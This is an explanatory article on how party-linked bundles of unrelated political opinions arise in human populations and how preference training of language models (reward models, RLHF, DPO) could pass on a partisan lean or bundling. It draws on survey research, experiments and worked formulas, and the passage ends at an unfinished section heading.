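# Partisan bundling of unrelated opinions in the human preference data used to train AI

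## What is partisan bundling, and why might it matter for AI training?

Partisan bundling is the tendency of people who support the same party to share opinions on issues that have no logical connection. Abortion and gun control in the United States are a standard example. The two issues involve different evidence and different moral considerations. Yet in Gallup polls that Washington University in St. Louis tabulates in its campus free speech toolkit, 86% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans called themselves pro-choice, while 88% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans wanted stricter laws on the sale of firearms. Someone who knows an American's view on abortion can therefore guess their view on guns better than chance.

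Companies train AI language models partly on human judgements of which of two answers is better. If the judges' opinions on unrelated issues tend to go together along party lines, a model trained on their judgements may learn to link those opinions too. Training it only on questions about guns might then shift its answers about abortion, or it might treat a user's view on one issue as a sign of their views on all the others.

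The link between two opinions can look stronger or weaker depending on how researchers measure it. They usually report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that one answer doesn't help predict the other with a straight line. Abramowitz (2021), in *Peak Polarization?*, combined several questions on each subject from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey and found a correlation of 0.48 between opinions on gun control and on cultural issues such as abortion and gay rights. Correlations between single questions can be much weaker. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *plus noise* (2015), called it "almost fruitless" to predict one specific position from an unrelated one, and pointed to the small correlation between gun and abortion answers in the General Social Survey.

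Part of the gap is probably noise. People misread a question or answer on a whim, and combining several questions cancels some of that. Suppose two opinions really correlate at 0.48, but each single question has a reliability of 0.6, meaning that the same people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.6. The observed correlation then drops to 0.48 × √(0.6 × 0.6), or about 0.29. Some pairs of single questions do show a strong link, though. Ma and Powell, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 US adults how far they agreed with 64 statements. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society. (Their participants were paid online volunteers, with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans, so the figure may not carry over to the whole country.)

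Political scientists call this predictability "constraint". The term comes from *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964), which gave it two senses. In the static sense, constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could predict the others. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes sharply progressive income taxes. In the dynamic sense, it is the probability that a change in one idea would require, from the person's own point of view, some compensating change in others. The word on its own usually has the static sense.

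A bundle is a set of positions that people in a population tend to hold together, although none of them implies another. Converse wrote that ideas spread in "packages", which people come to see as natural wholes.

Many people are cross-pressured, meaning they hold one party's position on some issues and the other party's on others. For example, someone might want both stricter gun laws and a ban on abortion. The Gallup figures imply that between 26% and 49% of Republicans disagree with their party's majority on guns, abortion or both. The overlap is unknown because the two questions came from separate polls. PRRI's *New 50-State Survey Data* (2026) worded its abortion question differently and found more dissent, with 38% of Republicans saying abortion should be legal in most or all cases. Pew Research Center's *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (2026) sorts the US public into nine groups and describes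 many Americans as holding a mix of values that does not fit neatly into either major party.

Surveys that place everyone on a single left–right line tend to hide these people. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) reviews earlier American research by Treier and Hillygus, who found that many respondents at the midpoint of the scale hold firm views rather than moderate ones. They are left-wing on economic issues and right-wing on social issues, or the reverse.

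### When are two issues logically unrelated?

Two positions are logically unrelated when accepting or rejecting one gives no reason by itself to accept or reject the other. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, treats two issues as unrelated if a position on one does not commit a person to any position on the other. Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, objects that Joshi's definition counts too many issues as unrelated. Supporting government-funded health care does not commit anyone to supporting government-funded schools, but the two questions plainly bear on each other.

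Another philosopher, Michael Huemer, proposed that two beliefs are unrelated if the truth of either would not be evidence for or against the other. Hedden objects that once opinions cluster, the clustering is itself evidence. If one group turns out to be right about abortion, that is some reason to trust the same group about guns. Hedden therefore counts only the evidence that bears directly on each question and leaves out evidence about who believes what. The words "by itself" in the definition above also exclude that evidence.

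Hedden considers several deeper principles that might connect the issues. Belief in small government does not explain why conservatives favour banning abortion, since a ban is a large intrusion into private life. Concern for the weak does not obviously separate the parties on abortion either, since opponents of abortion say they are defending the weakest of all, and it has no bearing on whether climate change is a serious problem.

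If logic joined liberal social views to left-wing economic views, the two should go together in most countries. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) reports a correlation between people's positions on these two dimensions of 0.54 in the United States, but a median of 0.01 across 96 countries. This makes logic a poor general explanation of the American bundle. It does not rule out a real connection between some particular pair of American issues, because the issues that make up each dimension vary from country to country.

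Joshi argues that a bundle is a sign of error, though this too is disputed. If one party's supporters were right about a long list of unrelated issues, the other party's supporters would have to be reliably wrong about all of them, and it is hard to think of a psychological process that would make people so consistently wrong. Joshi concludes that partisans should moderate their views.

Hedden answers with a simple model in which some people think independently, with better than even odds of being right on each question, and everyone else copies an opinion leader. With seven yes-or-no questions and a 60% chance of being right on each, about 2.8% (0.6⁷) of the independent thinkers get everything right, while 0.16% get everything wrong. No other combination of answers is as common among them as the fully correct one. So the independent thinkers cluster around the truth, and any other cluster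 consists of followers. Even if Hedden is right, an outsider can't tell from the argument which cluster is which, and a training procedure that rewards agreement with human judges provides no way to determine this.

### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue a passage but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers then train it further on instructions and preferences to produce the tuned model that the public uses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) describes the usual procedure for the preference stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

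Preference data are records of which answers people judged to be better. An annotator, a person hired or invited to judge answers, reads a prompt and two or more answers to it and marks which is better. The prompt might ask for help with a spreadsheet or, in the wording of *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights.

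Next, developers fit a reward model to the data. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, with higher numbers for answers that annotators would be likelier to choose. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

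$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1)+\exp(r_2)}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. To fit the reward model, the developers start with the annotators' choices and adjust the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the first answer, the best-fitting difference is about 1.

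In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The annotators' judgements therefore influence answers to prompts that no annotator ever saw. This is the purpose of the method, but it may also spread unintended patterns in those judgements.

The formula does not include who made each choice. A 73% majority could come from a crowd in which everybody slightly favours the first answer, or from a crowd of 100 in which 73 partisans would always choose it and 27 opponents never would. A pooled reward model, which developers fit to all annotators' choices together, gives the answers the same scores in both cases. A personalised reward model estimates a separate scoring rule for each person or group, so it can in principle distinguish the two crowds.

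Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the same pairs without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, and this change in likelihood serves as the reward. Developers can also replace the human annotator with another language model that compares the answers, often by following written principles, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Partisan bundles of opinions could enter through the human or machine judgements, or the base model could already have learned them as associations from text.

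### Lean and bundling

A model's position on an issue is the side its answers favour, and its lean is the side it favours on average across issues. Its positions are bundled if its position on one issue depends on its position on another. A model can favour one party on every issue without bundling, just as a person can reach ten left-wing conclusions by considering each question separately.

Four imaginary groups of 100 people show how far the two properties can diverge. Each person says yes or no to stricter gun laws and to legal abortion.

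| Group | Yes to both | Guns only | Abortion only | No to both | Support for each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed camps | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 1 |
| Even split, separate views | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0 |
| Left lean, separate views | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 0 |
| Unanimous | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | undefined |

Neither the opposed camps nor the evenly split group has an overall lean, but in the opposed camps one answer determines the other, while in the evenly split group it doesn't help predict it. The third group, which is unanimous, has a strong lean and no bundling. It resembles a chatbot that gives the same left-wing answers every time. A correlation measures whether two things vary together, and here nothing varies, so the formula divides zero by zero. For the same reason, a model's score on one political questionnaire can reveal a lean but not a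 correlation, however many questions the test contains.

Researchers can get the variation they need in two ways, which correspond roughly to Converse's two senses of constraint. One is to compare many people, or many personas, which are descriptions of real or imaginary people that a model is told to answer as. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, race, education, party and other details of real survey respondents. The simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as the real ones. This is evidence of bundling in how the models portray other people, but it leaves open whether a model's answers without a persona are bundled in the same way.

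The other way is to change one position and see whether the others change. Coppock and Green (2022) point out that this is harder for the researcher, who must first find something that moves an opinion. That is difficult with human subjects, but with a language model it takes only some extra training. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, with right-leaning answers for one copy and left-leaning answers for another. The text didn't mention parties or politicians. Each copy's answers on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste moved in the same political direction as its training. This is cross-issue transfer, a change in a model's position on one issue caused by training it on another. Graham and colleagues used example answers for the model to imitate, not comparisons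 between answers, so their result shows that models can bundle positions across subjects, but not that preference training causes the bundling.

The central question is whether models learn separate views on separate issues from preference data, or party packages. If a model has learned separate views, training it towards stricter gun laws should leave its answers on abortion roughly unchanged, and it should not treat users differently on abortion because they favour gun control. If it has learned a package, the same training should shift its answers on both issues, and it will repeatedly misjudge a user who wants stricter gun laws and a ban on abortion, because it assumes that the user's views follow party lines.

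## Why do people's opinions on unrelated issues go together?

Political scientists have two main explanations for why opinions on unrelated issues go together. People may adopt whole packages of opinions from a party or another group, or some deeper value or temperament may influence their opinions on issues that look separate. A link copied from a party can weaken or reverse when the party changes its position, whereas a link that comes from temperament should appear in most countries and outlast most party leaders.

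### Converse on what ties opinions together

Converse described logical, psychological and social sources of constraint among opinions, and considered logic the least important. Logic does constrain some opinions, since nobody can consistently want the government to spend more, collect less revenue and improve its budget balance. Yet Americans who favoured more welfare services at the time also tended to be the most insistent on cutting taxes. People feel a logical constraint only if they think about the two ideas together. In an experiment that Converse recounts, the psychologist William McGuire scattered the parts of a few syllogisms through a long questionnaire for students. A week later their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections.

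Psychological constraint comes from a broad principle that seems to justify many narrower positions. Converse's example is belief in the survival of the fittest. But such principles still allow many combinations of positions. The Shakers, an American religious sect, dressed plainly and withdrew from the world much as the Amish do, yet they prized machinery and invented a forerunner of the washing machine.

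Opinions on unrelated issues go together for two social reasons. First, people in similar positions in society have similar interests and hear similar information, so they arrive at similar sets of opinions. Second, a very small number of people assemble ideas into systems, and everyone else receives the result more or less ready-made. Converse thought that far more people learn which ideas go together than learn why. Most Americans had picked up the idea that communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. The combinations also change over time. The temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right when Converse was writing, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

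If packages of opinions spread from political elites, the people closest to politics should have the most predictable opinions. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the national electorate, using similar questions about domestic and foreign policy. The figures below are averages of a measure of association that, like a correlation, runs from −1 to 1.

| Average association | Candidates | Public |
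|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' views on a domestic issue predicted their views on foreign policy slightly better than voters' views on one domestic issue predicted their views on another.

Interviews from 1956 also support this. Only about 2.5% of the sample relied on an abstract standard such as the liberal–conservative scale to judge parties and candidates, and another 9% mentioned one without relying on it much. The largest group, 42%, judged them by whether they would be good for groups such as farmers or workers. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, and then said that private business should handle electric power and housing. Converse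 thought the man had never learned that this was the wrong answer for a Socialist.

### How much of the weakness is noise?

Surveys may make people look less consistent than they are. *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) attributed much of the instability in people's answers to measurement error rather than a lack of opinions. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged many questions on each subject and found more constraint among opinions than single questions had suggested.

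The standard correction rests on a simple model in which each answer is a person's real opinion plus random error. If the errors on two questions have nothing to do with each other, they don't affect how much the two answers vary together. They do make each answer more spread out. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so error always pulls it towards zero. The correction uses the two questions' reliabilities to undo this:

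$$\text{true correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

If two questions each have a reliability of 0.5 and their answers correlate at 0.20, the true correlation between the two opinions is 0.20 / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.40. Here, noise in the answers halves the measured correlation.

Noise in survey answers may explain a good part of the public's low constraint between issues in 1958, but probably not the weak connection between issues and party. Suppose Converse's candidates answered without error and the public had the same underlying constraint. To shrink the candidates' 0.53 on domestic issues to the public's 0.23, the public's answers would need a reliability of about 0.43, which is not absurd for a single survey question. If people reported their party preference perfectly, shrinking the party figure from 0.39 to 0.11 would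 take a reliability of about 0.08 on the issue questions, and questions that unreliable could not have produced the 0.23 between issues. This is only a rough check, because the formula is for ordinary correlations and Converse used a different coefficient.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as noise. The correction recovers real relationships between opinions if people would answer a clearer question consistently, but if they have no opinion and pick an answer to be polite, it describes relationships between opinions they don't hold. The correction can also overestimate these relationships when the errors are correlated. For instance, some people agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. This creates a correlation that has nothing to do with politics, which the formula then magnifies.

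### Sorting into parties, and what has changed since

The weak connection between people's opinions and their party grew stronger. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, followed 47 issues through American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. The correlation between opinion on an issue and party identification averaged 0.17 and rose by 0.05 per decade. It rose by 0.08 per decade for moral issues such as abortion and gay rights, which had almost no connection to party in the early 1970s. The correlation between opinions on two different issues averaged 0.15 and rose by only 0.02 per decade.

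These trends can differ because people can change parties without changing their minds. For example, a voter who opposes abortion but has always voted Democratic out of habit might switch to the Republicans once the parties take clear and opposite positions on abortion. The switch increases the correlation between views on abortion and party, but the voter's opinions on abortion, taxes and everything else stay the same. Baldassarri and Gelman concluded that most of the change was sorting of this kind. Wealthier people and those most interested in politics were partial exceptions, since their opinions became more tightly connected to one another.

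Measurement error somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two trends. People report their party more reliably than their view on a single issue, so error hides less of the trend in correlations with party than in correlations between issues. If the issue questions had a reliability of 0.5 and the party question 0.9, the corrected trends would be about 0.075 per decade for party and 0.04 for issues. The party trend would then be slightly less than twice the issue trend, rather than two and a half times.

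Even in 2004, few Americans held the full set of opinions associated with their party. Only about 15% of Republicans called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance. Just over 10% of Democrats called themselves liberal and took liberal positions on all three issues.

Later surveys show opinions lining up more closely with each other. *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (2024) measured how far eight topics divide Americans along the same lines, and found that this alignment increased between 2004 and 2020. The sociologist Austin Kozlowski reached a similar conclusion in work described in the Niskanen Center's *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*. He found that Americans still match their opinions to their party, but their views on economics, race, social questions and foreign policy increasingly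 line up with each other too. Abramowitz found that a single liberal–conservative dimension largely explained people's policy preferences in 2020. That result isn't directly comparable with Baldassarri and Gelman's 0.15, because it comes from a survey with many issue questions, and they also found higher constraint when they averaged several questions.

In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) had an algorithm divide survey respondents into the two groups whose members were most alike, without using party labels. They then measured the average distance between the groups' positions. Polarisation by this measure rose between 1988 and 2024 because the groups moved apart between 2008 and 2020. According to the University of Cambridge, where most of the team works, the groups' sizes and the range of opinion within each stayed the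 same.

When groups move apart on many issues without becoming more diverse internally, a person's opinion on one issue becomes a better predictor of their opinion on another. Suppose two groups of equal size have average positions a distance *d* on either side of the middle on every issue. Within each group, opinions on each issue have a standard deviation of *s*, and opinions on different issues are uncorrelated. Across both groups combined, the correlation between any two issues is then d² / (d² + s²). This correlation is 0.20 when *d* is half of *s*, and rises to 0.33 when *d* is 0.7 of *s*.

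### What happens when people change their minds?

Surveys can show that opinions go together but not why. Experiments can test this by changing one opinion and checking whether others change too. In *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, Coppock and Green gave people either nothing to read or one of four published opinion pieces, each making a libertarian case on a different subject: transport funding, a flat tax, health care for veterans or the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each subject. The participants were 3,001 and 2,524 people from two online pools, and an elite sample of 2,181 people drawn from mailing lists of congressional staff, journalists and others who work in politics or finance.

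The articles were persuasive on their own subjects, with statistically significant effects in 39 of 48 tests. On the other subjects, only 9 of 144 tests were significant, and about 7 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The average spillover was 1.4% of the direct effect. All four articles criticized government waste and interference, so readers who accepted that general criticism had good reason to apply it to the other subjects. Spillover was no greater among the elites, even though their opinions on different subjects correlated at 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.00 in the online pools.

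The same thing happened with much more closely related issues. Coppock and Green asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and told half the respondents that the employers had deeply held religious convictions. This addition raised agreement by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale. It had no clear effect on answers about same-sex marriage or school prayer, although the correlations between answers to all these questions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

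Coppock and Green acknowledge that the people an article persuades may be those whose opinions were least connected to begin with. They also cite an exception to their finding, an experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights. Still, if constraint normally comes from reasoning from one issue to another, it is odd that such reasoning is so hard to detect, particularly among people who follow politics for a living.

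Coppock and Green suspect that people's opinions become consistent because others point out their inconsistencies. In a further experiment, they found respondents who said they wanted a smaller government but also more spending on education, and pointed out the inconsistency to half of them. That half then scored 0.17 lower than the rest on a scale from −1 (cut spending on all five of the other programmes asked about) to 1 (increase spending on all five). In a replication, the difference was 0.15. Politicians and activists hear this kind of criticism constantly, which might explain why their opinions are so consistent.

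### Norms, cues and chance

Groenendyk, Kimbrough and Pickup (2022), in *How Norms Shape the Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, tested the idea of social pressure more directly. They asked 497 liberals and 464 conservatives for their views on 16 issues, and how far others on their own side would approve of a vote for a candidate who supported each policy. Some respondents could earn two dollars by matching the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the group's expectations rather than their own hopes.

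A single left–right dimension accounted for 52% of the variation in what respondents thought their group expected, but only 37% of the variation in their own opinions. Nearly everyone disagreed with their group on at least one issue, and in a little under 40% of these cases they knew they were doing so. This complicates Converse's explanation that people hold mixed opinions because nobody has told them which opinions go together, since some people know what their group expects and disagree.

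Groenendyk and colleagues also varied the order of the questions. Respondents who had just thought about their group's expectations gave personal opinions closer to those expectations. The average difference was 0.28 points among liberals and 0.22 among conservatives, on a scale where the largest possible distance was 10. People with no ideological identity, who answered about a group that wasn't theirs, showed no significant change. The effect is small, but it came from only a reminder. Respondents may have changed what they were willing to say rather than what they believed.

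Party leaders can also influence which policies their supporters favour. Barber and Pope (2019), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used the fact that Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. They told some respondents that Trump backed the liberal side of a policy and others that he backed the conservative side. Republicans tended to move towards whichever side they were told Trump backed. If conservative principles had been driving their answers, hearing that Trump backed the liberal side should have had little effect.

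Macy and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested whether chance could be enough to explain why a party has one set of positions rather than another. They recruited 4,581 people for two experiments and divided each experiment's participants among ten separate "worlds". In eight worlds, participants could see whether Democrats or Republicans had so far been more likely to agree with each statement. In the other two, they could not. Seeing this information produced much larger gaps between the parties, but a position that Democrats adopted in one world could become the Republican position in another, depending on how the first few people happened to answer.

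The experiment shows that a bundle of opinions can look as if it follows from a philosophy even though it started by accident. It doesn't show that Democrats might just as easily have ended up opposing abortion, because it used statements on which the parties had no familiar positions. Churches, unions and regional loyalties influenced the positions the parties actually took.

Bundles can also form without party labels. Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, showed Americans a message for or against joining a Pacific trade agreement, either on its own or alongside the same speaker's opinion on abortion. When readers disagreed with the speaker about abortion, support after the message in favour of the agreement was 13 percentage points lower than when they saw that message alone, and lower than among people who saw no message. The message against the agreement became 20 points less effective.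 Agreeing with the speaker about abortion made no significant difference to the effect of either message. The loss of persuasiveness disappeared when the two opinions came from different sources, but it remained among political independents and when Bonomi described the source as non-partisan.

One such message could produce a noticeable correlation. Suppose the public is evenly split on abortion and everyone hears a pro-choice speaker recommend the trade agreement. Support for the agreement would end up about 15 percentage points higher among pro-choice listeners than among pro-life ones, creating a correlation of at least 0.15 where there was none before. That is as large as the average correlation between issues in Baldassarri and Gelman's surveys. Bonomi measured opinions right after the message, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

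This is consistent with Coppock and Green's result. Their readers saw an argument about one subject and did not apply it to others, while Bonomi's readers saw two opinions from one speaker and let one count against the other. People seem to connect issues mainly through who else holds the opinions, and much less by working out what one opinion implies about another.

### Could shared values or temperament explain it?

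*A Political Spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg, 2026) describes another explanation, associated with John Jost and John Hibbing among others, that a liberal or conservative outlook pervades people's lives and may be partly innate. Someone who dislikes change and disorder, for example, might favour strict immigration rules, harsh sentences and traditional marriage even if no party had grouped those positions together.

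Self-described party loyalty can't fully explain the correlations between issues in Baldassarri and Gelman's data. If party identification were the only thing connecting two issues, the correlation between them would equal the product of each issue's correlation with party. Issues had an average correlation with party of 0.17, which gives a product of about 0.03. The actual correlation between issues averaged 0.12 for issues from different domains and 0.23 for issues from the same one. Correcting for noise, with the reliabilities assumed earlier, raises all the figures but leaves a similar gap. Values may explain part of the gap, but so may income, religion and region, and some pairs of issues from different domains have a real connection, such as affirmative action and spending on the poor. People can also adopt a set of opinions from a church or a television channel without identifying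 with a party.

If a conservative temperament made people both socially traditional and economically right-wing, the two should go together in almost every country. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2019), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, examined surveys from 99 nations and found that a positive correlation was uncommon. A negative correlation was more common, meaning that people who wanted traditional values also tended to want economic protection from the state.

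*What Societies Are Polarized About* finds a more even split, with a positive correlation in 52% of 96 countries and a median of 0.01. The United States is at 0.54, and the closest countries are Canada at 0.48 and the Netherlands at 0.37. Sweden is at 0.18, Kenya, India and Turkey are between 0.11 and 0.16, and Hungary is at −0.16. Noise can't explain a median so close to zero, because the two scales have reliabilities of about 0.70 and 0.74 across the whole dataset, and correcting for that would raise the median only to about 0.014.

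Social and economic views also go together more among people interested in politics, but only in some countries. In the ten countries where these views are clearly linked, the correlation between them rises from 0.12 among the third of people least interested in politics to 0.28 among the most interested third. Elsewhere it stays near zero regardless of interest. This would make sense if people learn the local package of opinions by paying attention to politics, and if many countries have no such package. Interested people may also answer questions more carefully, but this could explain the whole difference only if the least interested third's answers were less than half as reliable as those of the most interested third.

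The temperament view could still hold if the same disposition leads people to support different policies in different places. In a country with a long history of state ownership, a person who dislikes change might defend both the welfare state and the traditional family. This is plausible, and the cross-national figures don't rule it out. But temperament alone then wouldn't determine which positions go together, because what each position stands for would depend on local history.

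Sabin-Miller and colleagues suggest a compromise in which most people form opinions on some other basis but have learned to describe them in left–right terms, much as one learns a foreign language. In their survey of 508 Americans, people who placed themselves near the middle of the left–right scale varied more from issue to issue than people towards the ends, so many apparent moderates held a mixture of liberal and conservative views.

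The evidence for copying also bears on the dispute between Joshi and Hedden about whether bundles are a sign of error. Hedden's defence of partisans depends on one side having reasoned its way to its opinions while the other copied. The experiments suggest that copying is common on both sides, so neither can assume that it is the one that reasoned. If a party could have taken the opposite position on an issue by chance, the agreement of its millions of supporters adds very little evidence about who is right. This doesn't show that they are wrong, and it gives someone who worked through each question separately no reason to move towards a position between the two parties.

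### Which correlations should a model treat as informative?

A correlation can help in guessing a person's opinion even if it arose by accident. If 50% of people say yes to each of two questions and the answers correlate at *r*, guessing that a person answers both the same way will be right in (1 + r) / 2 of cases. Baldassarri and Gelman found an average correlation of 0.12 between issues from different domains, which would make the guess right 56% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A model that has to guess would be right to use such a correlation, but only in proportion to its strength, and it should drop the guess as soon as the person says what they think.

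Noise in survey answers also limits what a model can infer from them. In the earlier example, the true correlation between two opinions was 0.40 and each question had a reliability of 0.5. A person's answer on one issue is only a noisy sign of their settled opinion on it, so the right figure for predicting their settled opinion on the other issue is 0.40 × √0.5, or about 0.28. For predicting their next survey answer on that other issue, it is 0.20. A model that used 0.40 would ignore this noise and infer too much from a single answer.

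A model that predicts one opinion from another also needs a correlation from the right population. Suppose it uses the half of a country's social scale a person falls in to guess their half of the economic scale. If the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the American correlation of 0.54 would make the guess right about 68% of the time. In Hungary, the same rule would be right about 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. Even within the United States, a correlation measured among politically engaged people will overstate how well one opinion predicts another among everyone else, and one from the 1970s won't reflect the current connection between views on abortion and party.

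These correlations don't give a model a reason to change its answer on one issue because its answer on another has changed. It has a reason only if the issues are connected, as spending, taxes and the deficit are, or if the same evidence bears on both. Readers in Coppock and Green's study changed their minds about Wall Street but not about the flat tax. A model that learns a new position on guns and then also changes its position on abortion shows more dynamic constraint, the tendency for a change in one opinion to change others, than congressional staff and political journalists did.

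## How could training on preferences teach a model a party line?

Suppose 100 annotators judge answers about two logically unrelated policies, A and B. Forty-five support both policies, 15 only A, 15 only B and 25 neither. Each policy has 60 supporters, and opinions on the two have a correlation of 0.375. In a second group of 100, each policy also has 60 supporters, but a person's view on A doesn't help predict their view on B. In that group, 36 people support both policies, 24 only A, 24 only B and 16 neither.

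Every annotator compares an answer that supports A with one that opposes it, and separately does the same for B. If they all choose the answer they agree with, the supporting answer gets 60 of the 100 choices on each issue, in both crowds. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a 60–40 split into a score gap of ln(60/40), or 0.41, so a pooled reward model learns the same scores from either crowd. The crowds differ only in which choices came from the same person, and a pooled model doesn't receive that information.

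Correlation between annotators' opinions is therefore not enough to teach a pooled reward model a party line, at least when each question covers one issue.

### What pooling keeps and what it discards

This example is a simple case of a general result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but that the reward model doesn't receive as input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that a pooled reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of comparisons it would win, on average, against the other possible answers.

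Training raises an answer's score if the answer wins more often than its score predicts, and lowers the score if it wins less often. The scores settle when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score means a higher predicted win rate, the answers end up ranked by how often they win.

Win rates don't measure how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps mostly well-off students apply to college. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The few students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain, but each comparison counts equally.

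Win rates also don't show who chose what. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) studied how much a developer can learn about a population from very few choices per person. They assume that each person values an answer by a weighted sum of its features. One comparison per person reveals the population's average preferences, but not how widely preferences vary or which ones go together. Two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the whole distribution. In the example, a developer who asked each annotator about both policies would find that 45 people support both in the correlated crowd and 36 in the other.

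A dataset without annotator identities is no better than one with a single choice per person, however many choices each annotator made. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) contains a related proof that, without information about annotators, no estimator from a very broad class can reliably measure how much their preferences vary.

A party package can still enter through five routes, and they don't all teach the same thing.

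| Route | Source of the link between A and B | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| One party dominates the annotators | None, since the majority wins each issue separately | A lean |
| Issues share internal features | Text that the base model learned from | Bundling |
| Answers contain several positions | Annotators who judge the combination as a whole | Bundling if they do, otherwise a lean |
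| The reward model is personalised | Correlation between annotators' opinions | Bundling in its guesses about users |
| An AI writes the judgements | The AI's expectations about people | A lean if it judges as itself, bundling if it imitates many people |

### When one party dominates the annotators

If most annotators support one party, that party's position tends to win on every issue. Suppose 90 of the 100 annotators support policies A and B, and 10 support neither. The score gap rises to ln(90/10), or 2.20, on each issue. The model favours both policies, as a loyal party member would, but it has learned the majority's preference on each one separately. If the developers reversed the judgements about A, the evidence about B would stay the same.

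Even a modest majority can produce a model that looks very partisan. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the last stage of training. In the ideal case, the tuned model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

$$P_{\text{start}}(\text{answer}) \times \exp(\beta \times \text{score})$$

where P_start is the probability before this stage and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to support or oppose each policy. With β at 1 and a score gap of 0.41, the tuned model supports each policy 60% of the time. With β at 5, it supports each policy 88% of the time. If its answers on the two issues are independent, it then supports both in 78% of cases, although only 45% of the annotators do. It would do exactly the same after training on the uncorrelated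 crowd.

Some developers go further and keep only the majority's choice in each comparison before training, a practice that Halpern and colleagues find in many prominent systems. In the example, the data would then leave out the views of the 40 people who oppose each policy.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026), Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues used DPO to train pairs of copies of the same model on simulated choices about 500 survey questions. In each pair, one copy was trained on choices from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other on choices from the reverse mix. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ most. The copies gave different answers to 41% of these questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 pairs, the copy trained mostly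 on Democratic choices gave the more Democratic answers on average. Some of the disagreement may be random, because the researchers didn't train two copies on the same mix of users for comparison, but its consistent direction is harder to attribute to chance.

The simulated users were much more uniform than real ones. Each simulated Democrat chose the answer that was most popular among real Democrats, so they never disagreed. Suppose 60% of real Democrats and 40% of real Republicans favour one of two answers. A real crowd that was 90% Democratic would choose that answer 58% of the time, for a score gap of 0.32. The simulated crowd would choose it 90% of the time, for a gap of 2.20. The experiment shows that a partisan crowd can move a model, but it probably overstates how far a real one would move it.

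The lean depends heavily on the mix of users. In a smaller test with one run per condition, Törnberg and colleagues replaced the two partisan crowds with users drawn from the whole survey population. The copies then disagreed on 3.8% of questions, down from 31.9%.

### When issues share internal features

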